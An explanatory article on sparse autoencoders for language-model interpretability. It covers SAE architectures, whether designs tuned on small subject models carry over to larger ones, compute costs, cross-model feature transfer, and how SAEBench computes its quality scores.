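# Choosing sparse autoencoder designs on small language models before scaling up

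## Sparse autoencoders and the small models used to develop them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a language model as a combination of a few parts from a large set. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained models produce their outputs, build SAEs because a person can often say what a single part stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, Arabic script, or the apostrophe in a possessive. The language model under study is called the SAE's subject model.

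Training an SAE on a large model takes a lot of compute, so researchers often choose a design using a small model and then train an SAE with that design on the model they want to study (the target model). This is useful only if the design that does best on the small model also does well on the target model.

### Activations and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer it has a list of d numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and d is the activation dimension. Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each token has a running vector called the residual stream. Each layer takes that vector as input and adds its output to it. Part of the output comes from an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and part from a multilayer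 perceptron (MLP), a block of simple units called neurons that works on one token at a time.

Many neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that fires on Korean text, HTTP requests, English dialogue and academic citations. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more properties of its input ("features") than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little.

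Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced superposition in tiny networks that had to fit five features into two dimensions. When the features were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. When directions overlap, activity along one looks like faint activity along its neighbours. But rare features seldom occur together, and a nonlinear step can filter out the faint activity. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the dimension, so larger spaces can hold many more features with little overlap.

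The nonlinear step matters for recovering the features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), describes the smallest case, in which two features share one dimension. As the features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers both almost perfectly, while every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

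### From activations to latents and back

Take one activation vector x of length d. An SAE of width n has n hidden units, usually many times more than d. The two steps, written out here for one hidden unit i at a time, follow Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(u_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\bigr), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

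$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, v_i$$

The encoder subtracts a learned offset b from x and takes the dot product of the result with each of n learned directions u_i, one per hidden unit. It adds a bias c_i to each of these scores and applies the activation function. ReLU, the simplest choice, sets negative scores to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output z is a list of n values, nearly all of them zero. The decoder multiplies each nonzero value by that unit's output direction v_i, sums the results and adds b back. The encoder directions make up one weight matrix and the output directions another. A latent is a hidden unit together with its output direction.

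Training adjusts the matrices and biases to minimise, averaged over many tokens,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The squared term measures the SAE's error in reconstructing the activation. The L1 term is the sum of the latent values, and it pushes most of them to zero, with a strength set by the coefficient λ. With the loss as written, an SAE can halve the L1 term without changing its output by halving every value in z and doubling the length of every decoder direction. Bricken and colleagues prevent this by holding the decoder directions at length one. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, instead multiply each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

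Two numbers, reconstruction error and L0, describe the outcome. Reconstruction error is the mean squared difference between x and its reconstruction, usually divided by the error of always guessing the average activation, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the guess. (Explained variance is one minus this ratio.) L0 is the number of latents active on a token, averaged over tokens for most designs. More active latents and greater width both make reconstruction easier, so one needs to know both to interpret a low error. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with a single active latent per token could reconstruct every activation perfectly without finding any structure.

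Some latents also die, meaning they stop activating. Templeton and colleagues, and later Gao and colleagues, count a latent as dead if it does not activate for 10 million tokens.

### The main architectures

The original design uses ReLU with an L1 penalty, which pulls latents below their proper values, an effect called shrinkage. If a single latent with a unit-length direction should take the value a, its share of the loss, (a − z)² + λz, is lowest at z = a − λ/2. The penalty also controls L0, the number of active latents, only indirectly, because the designer chooses λ and has to train the autoencoder to find out what L0 it produces.

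The Gated SAE addresses shrinkage by splitting the encoder into two paths. One determines whether a latent is on, the other determines how strongly, and the penalty applies only to the first. TopK removes the penalty and instead keeps the k largest latents on each token and sets the rest to zero, so the designer chooses L0 directly. BatchTopK applies the same cut across a whole batch of tokens, so k becomes an average and a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one.

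JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold, passes values above it unchanged, and penalises the number of active latents directly. This count has no useful gradient, so training uses an approximate one. Matryoshka SAEs usually keep BatchTopK's selection and add reconstruction losses for nested groups of latents. For example, one loss might require the first 4,096 latents to reconstruct the activation on their own, another the first 8,192, and another all 16,384. These losses are meant to stop narrow latents from taking over part of what general latents represent.

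*Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to the open-source training library SAELens, now labels Gated, TopK and ReLU with L1 as legacy designs and the other three as state of the art.

### What the designer has to settle

An SAE architecture fixes the activation function and the form of the loss. Researchers must still choose the width, the sparsity (set through λ or k), the learning rate (which scales each training update), the number of training tokens, the layer and the place within it from which to take activations, and how to normalise those activations before they enter the SAE.

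The worked example in the SAELens guide trains an SAE on the 1,024 outputs of the only MLP in a one-layer model with 21 million parameters. The SAE uses ReLU with an L1 penalty (λ = 5) and has 16,384 latents. It trains at a learning rate of 0.00005 for 30,000 steps of 4,096 tokens, or about 123 million tokens in all. Its two weight matrices hold 2 × 16,384 × 1,024 numbers, or roughly 34 million, so the SAE is larger than the model it is meant to explain. Bricken and colleagues did the same calculation for an MLP of width 10,000 and an SAE with a hundred latents per neuron. They got about 20 billion parameters, and thought that training such an SAE might take more compute than training the original model.

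Templeton and colleagues also used λ = 5, on a far larger model. The same value can be used in both set-ups because both first rescale the activations to a standard average size; in Templeton and colleagues' case, the average squared length equals d. Without rescaling, the effect of a given λ would depend on the size of a model's activations. Doubling every activation quadruples the squared error but only doubles the penalty, so the same λ would give the penalty half as much weight relative to the error.

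The best value for one setting may depend on the others, so it isn't safe to tune each one alone. Testing even some of the combinations takes many training runs. For *SAEBench*, a benchmark for SAEs, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 SAEs to compare seven architectures at three widths and a range of sparsities on two language models.

### Small subjects and larger ones

The models that need the least compute have a single layer. One is GELU-1L, an open model trained on ordinary text and named after the activation function in its MLP. The TinyStories models were trained on a narrower range of text. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories in the vocabulary of a three- or four-year-old, then trained models of 1 to 33 million parameters on them. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters and an activation dimension of 256 wrote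 fluent stories several paragraphs long, as did some models with only one layer. The next larger models are GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the smaller members of Pythia, a family of open models built in graded sizes for research.

The larger models that researchers usually study are also open: Google's Gemma 2, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Gemma 2 is popular in large part because of Gemma Scope, a free collection of more than 400 JumpReLU SAEs. Shi and colleagues describe the collection as covering every layer of the 2B and 9B models and some layers of the 27B.

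| Subject model | Parameters | Layers | Residual stream dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 3 million, without embeddings | 1 | 512 |
| TinyStories, one-layer version | 21 million | 1 | 1,024 |
| Pythia-70M | 70 million | 6 | 512 |
| GPT-2 small | about 125 million | 12 | 768 |
| Pythia-160M | 160 million | 12 | 768 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 billion | 26 | 2,304 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 32 | 4,096 |
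| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 36 | 4,096 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9 billion | 42 | 3,584 |

Llama-3.1-8B has more than a hundred times as many parameters as Pythia-70M, but its activation vectors have only eight times as many dimensions. An SAE's only input is the activation vector, so measured by dimension, the two models are closer in size than their parameter counts suggest. But dimension is a poor guide to what the vector contains. The one-layer TinyStories model has almost half as many dimensions as Gemma-2-2B, yet it was trained only on children's stories.

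### From toy data to GPT-4, 2022 to 2024

Work on SAEs for language models began with synthetic data. In late 2022, the AI safety company Conjecture published preliminary results in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Its researchers generated artificial activations from twice as many known directions as dimensions, and found that a plain autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the directions. This worked even when the penalty varied by almost a factor of ten. Since nobody knows the true directions in a real model, the researchers also looked for signs of good settings that could be checked without them: the point at which latents begin to die, flat stretches in the loss, and agreement between SAEs of different widths.

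They then tried those signs on a six-layer transformer with 256 dimensions, but the signs did not carry over. No latents died even in the widest SAEs, the flat stretches no longer had clear peaks, and SAEs of different widths often did not match. One author later suspected that these SAEs had not been trained for long enough. The toy experiments had also suggested that wider SAEs need a larger λ, an early case of a setting that seemed to depend on scale only because of its units. The code divided the penalty by the width, which the same author later called "pretty silly", so doubling the width halved the penalty on each latent.

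Two groups applied the method to language models in the autumn of 2023. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. They used one matrix for both encoder and decoder. Their latents scored as easier to interpret than the directions found by older methods, though the advantage shrank in later layers. Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, used a one-layer transformer with a 128-dimensional residual stream and 512 MLP neurons. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion of its activation vectors.

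Bricken and colleagues' main findings held up when Neel Nanda repeated the work on a one-layer GELU model, but some details differed. Bricken and colleagues had to keep reviving dead latents during training. Nanda saw no dead latents, but more than half of his latents fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Training problems therefore differed even between two subject models of about the same depth. Bricken and colleagues listed among their open questions how the best ratio of width to activation dimension, and the amount of data, would change with a larger subject model.

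Within a year both Anthropic and OpenAI had SAEs on production models. Templeton and colleagues published theirs on Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024, and Gao and colleagues followed with GPT-4. The settings had moved a long way from the one-layer work:

| | One-layer transformer, 2023 | Claude 3 Sonnet, 2024 | GPT-4, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation function | ReLU | ReLU | TopK |
| Width | 512 to 131,072 | 1, 4 and 34 million | up to 16 million |
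| Sparsity control | several values of λ | λ = 5, fewer than 300 active | fixed k |
| Learning rate | compared across several runs | extrapolated from a fitted trend, then a narrow sweep | extrapolated from small-scale sweeps |
| Training tokens | 8 billion | set by a scaling law | 40 billion |
| Site | MLP neurons | residual stream, middle layer | residual stream, five sixths of the way up |
| Input normalisation | learned offset only | one scale factor for all inputs | centre each input, scale it to length one |

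On Sonnet, the SAEs explained at least 65% of the variance and had latents for people, places, sarcasm and bugs in code. The share of dead latents rose with width, from about 2% in the smallest SAE to 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. Gao and colleagues reported only 7% dead at 16 million latents. They attributed this to a different way of initialising the encoder and an extra loss term that trains dead latents on what the live ones fail to reconstruct.

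In 2023, the main doubt had been whether the method would work on large models, and it did. It is harder to say how much of the design carried over from small ones. Templeton and colleagues fitted new scaling laws, formulas for how the loss and the best settings change with the computing budget, before choosing the length of their largest training run. Gao and colleagues worked on both GPT-2 small and GPT-4, but according to a footnote, each result either looked qualitatively similar on the two or came from only one of them. Neither team trained the best small-model design unchanged on the large model and compared its performance with that of the best design for the large model. The table therefore does not show which settings changed because the model was larger, which changed because researchers had learned more in the meantime, and which researchers could have found from the start with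 a careful experiment on a one-layer model.

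## Why tune on a small model, and what must be true for it to work

The argument for tuning on a small model has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Training an SAE on a small model costs much less than training one on the target model.
2. The same budget therefore pays for more runs, so a researcher can compare more designs and repeat each one with several random seeds.
3. Small and large language models represent information in similar ways.
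4. So the design that wins on the small model will do well on the target model.

We can mostly settle the first two premises with arithmetic, but the third is an empirical claim about language models. Even if all three are true, the conclusion also assumes that similar SAE designs work well on models with similar representations.

Developers of language models reason similarly. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes a developer who cannot afford a full search on a large model, finds the best settings on a small one, and hopes to deduce the large model's settings from them. In that case, however, the small model is a smaller version of the network the developer wants to train, and the training text can stay the same. An SAE is trained on the subject model's activations, so changing the subject model changes the training data.

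### What it means for a choice to carry over

A choice made on a small model can carry over to a larger one in three ways. A value transfers if the same number, such as a learning rate of 0.0003, is best on both models. A rule transfers if the best number changes with scale according to a formula that researchers can fit on small runs. A ranking transfers if the options keep the same order from best to worst, even if their scores change. Choices that aren't numbers, such as whether to use TopK or JumpReLU, can only transfer as a ranking.

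Whether a tuning result counts as a fixed value or a scaling rule can depend on the units. Language-model developers often use maximal update parameterization, or μP, which rescales the learning rate as a network gets wider. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a base width of 128 and divides the learning rate of most weight matrices by the ratio of the new width to 128. At width 1,024, the actual rate for those matrices is therefore an eighth of the rate the developer set. If the best set rate is the same at every width, the best actual rate for those matrices is inversely proportional to width.

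What a researcher finally wants to know is how much quality the shortcut costs. Write E_T(h) for the error on the target model of an SAE with design h, and h_S for the design that did best on the small model. The regret is

$$R = E_T(h_S) - \min_h E_T(h)$$

where the minimum runs over all the designs under consideration. If a rule g adjusts the design for scale, g(h_S) takes the place of h_S. Dividing R by the minimum gives the regret as a fraction of the best achievable error.

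Regret can be small even when transfer fails. Suppose three learning rates give errors of 0.200, 0.201 and 0.260 on the target model. If tuning on the small model selects the second, the best learning rate has not transferred, but the regret is only 0.001, or half a percent. Regret can also be large when the ranking mostly transfers, for example if only two of ten designs swap places but they are the top two and their errors on the target model are far apart.

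Measuring regret requires running the full search on the target model, which is the computation the small model was meant to avoid, so researchers measure it on targets of moderate size. For language-model training, *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?* (2026) compares a full sweep at each larger width with a single run that uses settings from a network of width 48. In the μP experiments above, using the best learning rate from width 128 raised the loss by at most 0.8% at widths up to 1,024. That regret is low, but μP is designed to keep the best learning rate fixed, and the experiments trained language models, so they don't show that SAE settings carry over as well.

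### What a small run saves

Each training token costs compute twice, once to produce the activation and once to train the SAE on it. Running a language model with N parameters takes about 2N operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. If the activations come from the middle layer, the second half of the model need not run, which leaves N. An SAE of width n on activations of dimension d has about 2nd weights. Its forward pass takes 4nd operations, and the backward pass, which computes how to change each weight, takes about twice as many. The total per token is

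$$C \approx N + 12nd$$

The operation counts in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) add up to slightly more, about 13nd. With 16 latents per dimension (n = 16d), the SAE's share is 192d², which gives these costs in billions of operations per token:

| Subject model | Producing the activation | Training the SAE | Total | Relative to Pythia-160M |
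|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.6 | 1.0 | 3.6 | 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.0 | 3.2 | 11.2 | 41 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.0 | 2.5 | 11.5 | 42 |

A run on Pythia-160M uses about a fortieth of the compute of an equally long run on Llama-3.1-8B. A search over five learning rates, five sparsity levels and three widths, with three seeds for each combination, requires 225 runs. The whole search on Pythia-160M uses about as much compute as five or six runs on Llama-3.1-8B. The gap widens if the larger model also needs more latents per dimension.

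In practice the saving in time can be much smaller. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026), training an SAE of about 16,000 latents on 800 million tokens with a single H100 GPU took about 3 hours for GELU-1L, 5 hours 43 minutes for Pythia-160M and 11 hours for Gemma-2-2B. By the formula, the Gemma run needs more than twenty times as much arithmetic as the GELU-1L run, yet it took less than four times as long. Differences in SAE type may explain some of this. Small models also tend to leave a fast GPU partly idle, and some steps, such as loading text, take just as long with a small model. Training several small SAEs on one GPU at once would recover part of the difference.

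The extra seeds in the second premise matter more for some scores than for others. Gadgil and colleagues trained each SAE five times. On Pythia-160M, the explained variance was 0.906 with a 95% interval of ±0.0003, so one run would have been enough to compare designs on reconstruction. They also scored how well each SAE helped to remove gender information from a classifier that predicts professions. For surgeons and psychologists, the score was 0.543 ± 0.262. With that much noise, a single run of each design gives almost no evidence about which is better.

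### Why not run cheap experiments on the target?

A researcher could instead train narrow SAEs, or train SAEs for fewer steps, on the target model itself, which would at least provide the right activations. Whether this is nearly as cheap depends on which steps cost the most.

Narrowing the SAE saves little compute on its own. Going from sixteen latents per dimension to four reduces the compute on Llama-3.1-8B from 11.2 to 8.8 billion operations per token, because most of the compute goes to running the language model. Shortening the run can save far more, but the Llama run would have to stop after 12 million tokens to use as little compute as a 500-million-token run on Pythia-160M. That is barely longer than the 10 million tokens over which researchers usually judge whether a latent is dead.

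The objection is much stronger if the researcher stores the activations once and reuses them for every run. For twenty runs of 100 million tokens each, with 16,384 latents on Llama-3.1-8B and 12,288 on Pythia-160M, the Llama runs cost about ten times as much as the Pythia runs when both models' activations are stored, instead of forty times as much. For a target the size of Gemma-2-2B, there is hardly any reason to use a smaller model, because training six SAEs of width 16,384 on its activations from 200 million tokens costs roughly a dollar.

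Short, narrow runs on the target model require extrapolating from few tokens and latents to many. A small model allows full-length runs, but the researcher has to extrapolate to a different model's activations. It isn't obvious which extrapolation is safer, and the answer may depend on the setting being tuned. The case for a small model is strongest when the target is very large, the search covers many combinations of settings, or a setting's effect appears only late in training.

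### A typical workflow

Gadgil and colleagues were studying whether several SAEs together do better than one, not whether settings transfer between models. They needed a reasonable SAE on each of three models as a starting point. On GELU-1L, they searched over learning rate, sparsity penalty and width, and chose the combination that came closest to explaining 90% of the variance while keeping L0 low. On the two larger models, they reused the learning rate, kept the number of latents about the same, and repeated the search only for sparsity.

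| | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE type | ReLU | TopK | JumpReLU |
| Learning rate | 0.0003 (searched) | 0.0003 (reused) | 0.0003 (reused) |
| Width | 16,384, or 32d (searched) | 16,128, or 21d (matched) | 16,128, or 7d (matched) |
| Sparsity setting | coefficient 0.75 (searched) | k = 128 (searched) | coefficient 0.75 (searched) |
| Explained variance | 0.875 | 0.906 | 0.920 |

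This shows that a learning rate chosen on a one-layer model was usable on a 26-layer model, since training did not fail and the SAEs reached roughly the intended explained variance. But Gadgil and colleagues tried no other learning rate on the larger models, so the regret is unknown. Their selection rule would also tend to hide a poor learning rate. They adjusted sparsity until the SAE explained about 90% of the variance, so a poor rate would mean using more active latents, and without a second rate to compare, we can't tell whether 128 was too many. The SAE type also changed along with the subject model, so if the learning rate had failed, it would have been hard to say which change was responsible.

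Their main experiment happens to be a better test of transfer, because it compares the same three options on every model. One option is a single SAE eight times as wide. Another, which they call naive bagging, averages the outputs of eight SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights. In boosting, each of eight SAEs learns to reconstruct what the earlier ones missed, and the outputs are added up. The explained variance was:

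| | GELU-1L | Pythia-160M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One wide SAE | 0.946 | 0.987 | 0.948 |
| Naive bagging | 0.895 | 0.929 | 0.974 |
| Boosting | 0.961 | 0.998 | 0.995 |

Boosting performs best on all three models, so choosing it on GELU-1L would also have been the right choice for Gemma-2-2B. The wide SAE beats naive bagging on both small models, but on Gemma it leaves 5.2% of the variance unexplained, twice as much as naive bagging. Agreement between two small models therefore doesn't guarantee the same ranking on a larger one. This reversal can't be attributed to model size alone, because the SAE type also changes and the options differ in sparsity. The wide SAE has about as many active latents as boosting, while naive bagging has more.

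### Moving an SAE from a small model to a larger one

If small and large models represent information in similar ways, an SAE trained on one should be usable on the other. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, using three pairs of models, each pair from the same family: Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

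For each pair, they chose a layer in the small model and found the layer in the large one that best matched it. They then trained two affine maps (a matrix multiplication plus a constant offset) on activations from ordinary web text. One map predicts the large model's activation from the small model's, and the other does the reverse. During training, they penalized the maps for failing to undo each other.

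To use a small model's SAE on the large model, one maps the large model's activation down, applies the SAE, and maps the result back up. Call the matrix of the downward map D and that of the upward map U. If latent i had encoder direction u_i and output direction v_i on the small model, the combined procedure is itself an SAE on the large model, with directions

$$u_i' = D^{\top} u_i, \qquad v_i' = U v_i$$

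and adjusted biases. No further training is necessary, but the new SAE has a built-in limit. All its output directions lie in a subspace with no more dimensions than the small model has. An SAE moved from Pythia-70M to Pythia-160M can write to at most 512 of the 768 dimensions.

Chen and colleagues checked the maps by converting the large model's activations into the small model's space and back, then running the rest of the large model on the result. They also measured how much variance each SAE left unexplained before and after transfer.

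| Pair | Rise in the large model's loss after the round trip | Unexplained variance on the small model | Unexplained variance after moving to the large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 4.7% | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 1.4% | 0.11 | 0.39 |
| Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 13% | 0.21 | 0.42 |

The round trip loses little, at least for the GPT-2 pair, so a linear map can fit most of what the larger model uses into the smaller model's space. But the moved SAEs leave 2 to 3.5 times as much variance unexplained on the larger model as they did on the small one.

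The moved weights work much better as a starting point for training. An SAE on Pythia-160M that started from them reached about 90% explained variance with 30% to 50% fewer operations than one that started from random weights, including the operations used to train the maps. This saving assumes that the small model's SAE already exists. Chen and colleagues estimate that training it takes about two-thirds as many operations as training the large model's SAE from scratch, so someone who had to train both would save nothing on this pair. At small widths, training the maps takes more operations than it saves.

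Some features moved much worse than others. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. For example, "I bought apples, bananas, and pears" might become a sentence about someone fostering cats, dogs and fish. They classed latents that were active on every version as structural and the rest as semantic. In GPT-2, the structural latents mostly kept their role after the move, while semantic latents tended to move either very well or hardly at all. Chen and colleagues suggest that a larger model may use its extra dimensions mainly for increasingly specific meanings, while the directions for basic language structure stay much the same.

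Chen and colleagues found a similar split when they moved steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. They moved vectors that make Gemma-2-2B answer in another language to Gemma-2-9B. The German vector worked on 83% of prompts, almost as often as one made on the larger model itself (85%). The Greek vector worked on 4%, compared with 87% for one made on the larger model, and the Czech vector never worked, compared with 55%. Vectors moved better for languages that were more common in the web text used to train the maps, so the failures may come from the maps being trained on very little Greek or Czech, and not from any difference between the models.

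The semantic latents that failed to transfer matter most when choosing an SAE design. People usually study a large model because it can do things a small one cannot. If the small model lacks the features behind those abilities, tests on it cannot show how well a design captures them.

### Other evidence that features are shared

Stitching fits a map between two sets of activations. Another approach is to train an SAE on each model and check whether the latents correspond. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired each latent in one model with the latent in the other whose activity correlated most strongly with its own. They then compared the geometry of the paired output directions. For a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and one of Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA, which measures how well linear maps can align the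 two sets, gave 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, of whether latents that are close together in one model are also close together in the other, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored almost zero.

These scores describe a minority of the latents. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spacing, pairs whose top tokens shared no keyword, and cases where several latents matched the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs. The Gemma comparison used only 22,500 tokens. A latent active on one token in 10,000 would be active only about twice, too few times to match it reliably, so the result is mostly about common features.

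In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained a single set of latents for four models of about a billion parameters each (Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3). Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but each latent is meant to represent the same thing in all four models. The shared SAE explained 96.6% as much variance as separate SAEs did. They also trained the shared latents with one model left out, froze them, and then trained only an encoder and decoder for that model. This reached about 98% of the performance of the model's own SAE.

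That is good evidence that models from different developers have a lot in common. But part of the training loss rewards latents for being interchangeable between models, so the training itself produces some of the agreement. The latents also matched more closely in when they were active than in what they did. Scores for how a latent relates to the model's input and output correlated at only about 0.5 between models. Since all four models are about the same size, the experiment can't show whether a model with a billion parameters shares its features with one a hundred times larger.

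Similarity scores can also be misleading when models differ in size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that common measures rise with the number of dimensions even when two sets of activations are unrelated. Reporting the best match among all pairs of layers inflates the score further, especially for deep models, which have more pairs. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the inputs to measure the scores that arise by chance. In their comparisons, mainly between vision and language models, the correction largely removed the apparent trend towards a common overall geometry in larger models, but agreement about which inputs are each other's nearest neighbours remained.

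Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the way Gröger and colleagues corrected for the choice of layers could have removed the trend, so the question is still open. Layer choice is less of a concern for Lan and colleagues' result, because they compared their scores with random pairings of the same latents, and the gap between 0.70 and 0.009 is too wide to come from picking a good pair of layers. The third premise looks roughly right for common features and for models of the same family and similar size. There is less evidence for rare features and large differences in scale, which is where people most want to rely on the premise.

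### Similar features do not imply the same best design

Even if the third premise held and the target model had exactly the same features as the small one, the best SAE design could still differ between the two models.

In the simplest case, the target model's activations are the small model's, rotated and multiplied by a factor *a*, so every feature has an exact counterpart. But the effect of an L1 penalty depends on the size of the activations, so λ must be *a* times as large on the target to give the same balance between error and sparsity. Rescaling both models' activations to the same size beforehand lets the same λ work for both.

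Rescaling can't always help. Suppose the small model has one strong feature and one weak feature, and their strengths are swapped in the target model. An affine map can still turn one model's activations into the other's without error, so the two models are identical by the standard of stitching. But an SAE that minimises squared error and has only one latent will keep the stronger feature, which is different in each model. With thousands of features, differences like this can change how many latents are worth having and how many should be active at once.

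The number of features a model has and the number it uses on each token matter as well. If two models have the same features but the larger one uses more of them on each token, the larger model's SAE needs a higher L0. If the larger model has all of the small model's features plus many more, it needs a wider SAE, even though the similarity scores for the shared features could be excellent.

The third premise isn't strictly necessary, either. How well an SAE design works depends on statistics such as how many features are active together and how unevenly they occur. A TopK SAE works the same way whether a feature stands for Greek text or Python code. The same design could therefore work best for two models with quite different features, if those statistics were alike.

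Comparisons of how designs behave on several models are more useful than any score for how similar the models are. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) makes such a comparison for crosscoders, a relative of SAEs that reads from several layers or models at once. With an added penalty on interactions between latents, the trade-off between reconstruction and how much each result depended on a single dominant latent looked very similar from Pythia-14M to Pythia-1B, a roughly seventyfold size range. *ScopeSAE* (2026) reports that its method kept its main advantages on four Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Because k grew in proportion to the activation dimension, the result supports a rule for choosing k but doesn't show that the k chosen for the smallest model would have worked on the largest.

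## What SAE quality scores can detect on a small model

A researcher can pick the better design on a small model only if that design also scores higher there, by more than chance would produce. Reconstruction error is steady enough to show such a difference, but a low error doesn't show that an SAE's latents correspond to anything in the subject model. Karvonen and colleagues therefore included several other scores in SAEBench, most of which need labelled text.

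### How SAEBench computes its scores

Loss recovered measures how well the subject model still predicts text when it has to work with the SAE's reconstruction. One runs the model three times on the same text: unchanged, with the reconstruction in place of the activations at one layer, and with those activations set to zero. If the prediction losses are H_orig, H_SAE and H_zero, the score is

$$\frac{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{SAE}}}{H_{\text{zero}} - H_{\text{orig}}}$$

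A score of 1 means that the reconstruction does not raise the model's loss. Zeroing a layer can raise the loss so much that even a mediocre SAE scores close to 1. For example, if the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.3 with the SAE and 12.0 with the layer zeroed, the score is 0.97, even though the SAE has raised the loss by 10%.

In automated interpretability, a language model reads passages that activate a latent and writes a short description of what the latent responds to. In a second call, the model gets only the description and 14 shuffled passages, and predicts which of them activate the latent. Ten of the passages are random and four come from text on which the latent was active. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over 1,000 latents. Most latents are inactive on most random passages, so always predicting "no" would score about 10/14, or 0.71, and the useful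 part of the scale starts there.

Sparse probing trains a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity. The benchmark has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a document is in French. The method averages each latent's activation over the tokens in each text, then picks the k latents whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. A logistic regression trained on only those k latents then classifies 1,000 new texts. If accuracy is high with k = 1, a single latent comes close to matching the concept.

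SAEBench has a score for feature absorption, a fault in SAEs. Suppose the subject model represents both "starts with S" and "snake". One would expect a latent for each to be active on the word "snake". But if the snake latent's output direction also includes the "starts with S" direction, the S latent can stay off. The reconstruction is just as good with one fewer active latent, so training for sparsity favours this arrangement. Someone studying the S latent then finds that it responds to most words beginning with S but misses a few for no visible reason.

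To measure absorption, one first trains a probe for each letter on the subject model's activations, which gives a direction p for that letter. Sparse probing then identifies the letter's main latents. On each token that the probe classifies correctly, let M be the part of the reconstruction along p that comes from the main latents, and A the part that comes from other latents pointing the same way. If the main latents supply less than the full amount present in the activation, the token's score is

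$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

and otherwise it is 0. If the S latent is silent on "snake" and the snake latent supplies everything, the score is 1. SAEBench averages over tokens and reports one minus the result, so that higher is better. At the default settings, any other active latent that points even slightly along p counts towards A, so some of the measured absorption may be accidental overlap.

Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier. One trains it to tell professors from nurses on texts in which every professor is male and every nurse is female, so it can rely on either profession or gender. A second probe, trained on gender, shows which N latents carry the most gender information. One sets those latents to zero and tests the biased classifier on balanced texts, which include female professors and male nurses. The score is

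$$\frac{\text{acc}_{\text{after}} - \text{acc}_{\text{before}}}{\text{acc}_{\text{oracle}} - \text{acc}_{\text{before}}}$$

where the oracle is a classifier trained directly on profession without the bias. (This is the score that varied so much between Gadgil and colleagues' five training runs.)

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends the idea to several classes, such as five professions, each with its own probe. The test zeroes the N latents that matter most to one class and measures how far each probe's accuracy falls. The score is the average fall for the targeted class minus the average fall for the others. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist probe's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the other probes' accuracy by 4, that class contributes 0.26.

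RAVEL tests whether changing latents changes the subject model's output. A trained mask selects which latent values to copy from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris", and the model then continues from the edited activations. The cause score measures how often the intended fact changes, so that the model places Paris in Japan. The isolation score measures how often other facts stay the same, such as that people in Paris speak French. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

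### The subject model has to represent the concept

No SAE can find a concept that is missing from the activations. If a small model doesn't represent a word's first letter, every design will do badly on a first-letter test, and any differences between their scores will have some other cause.

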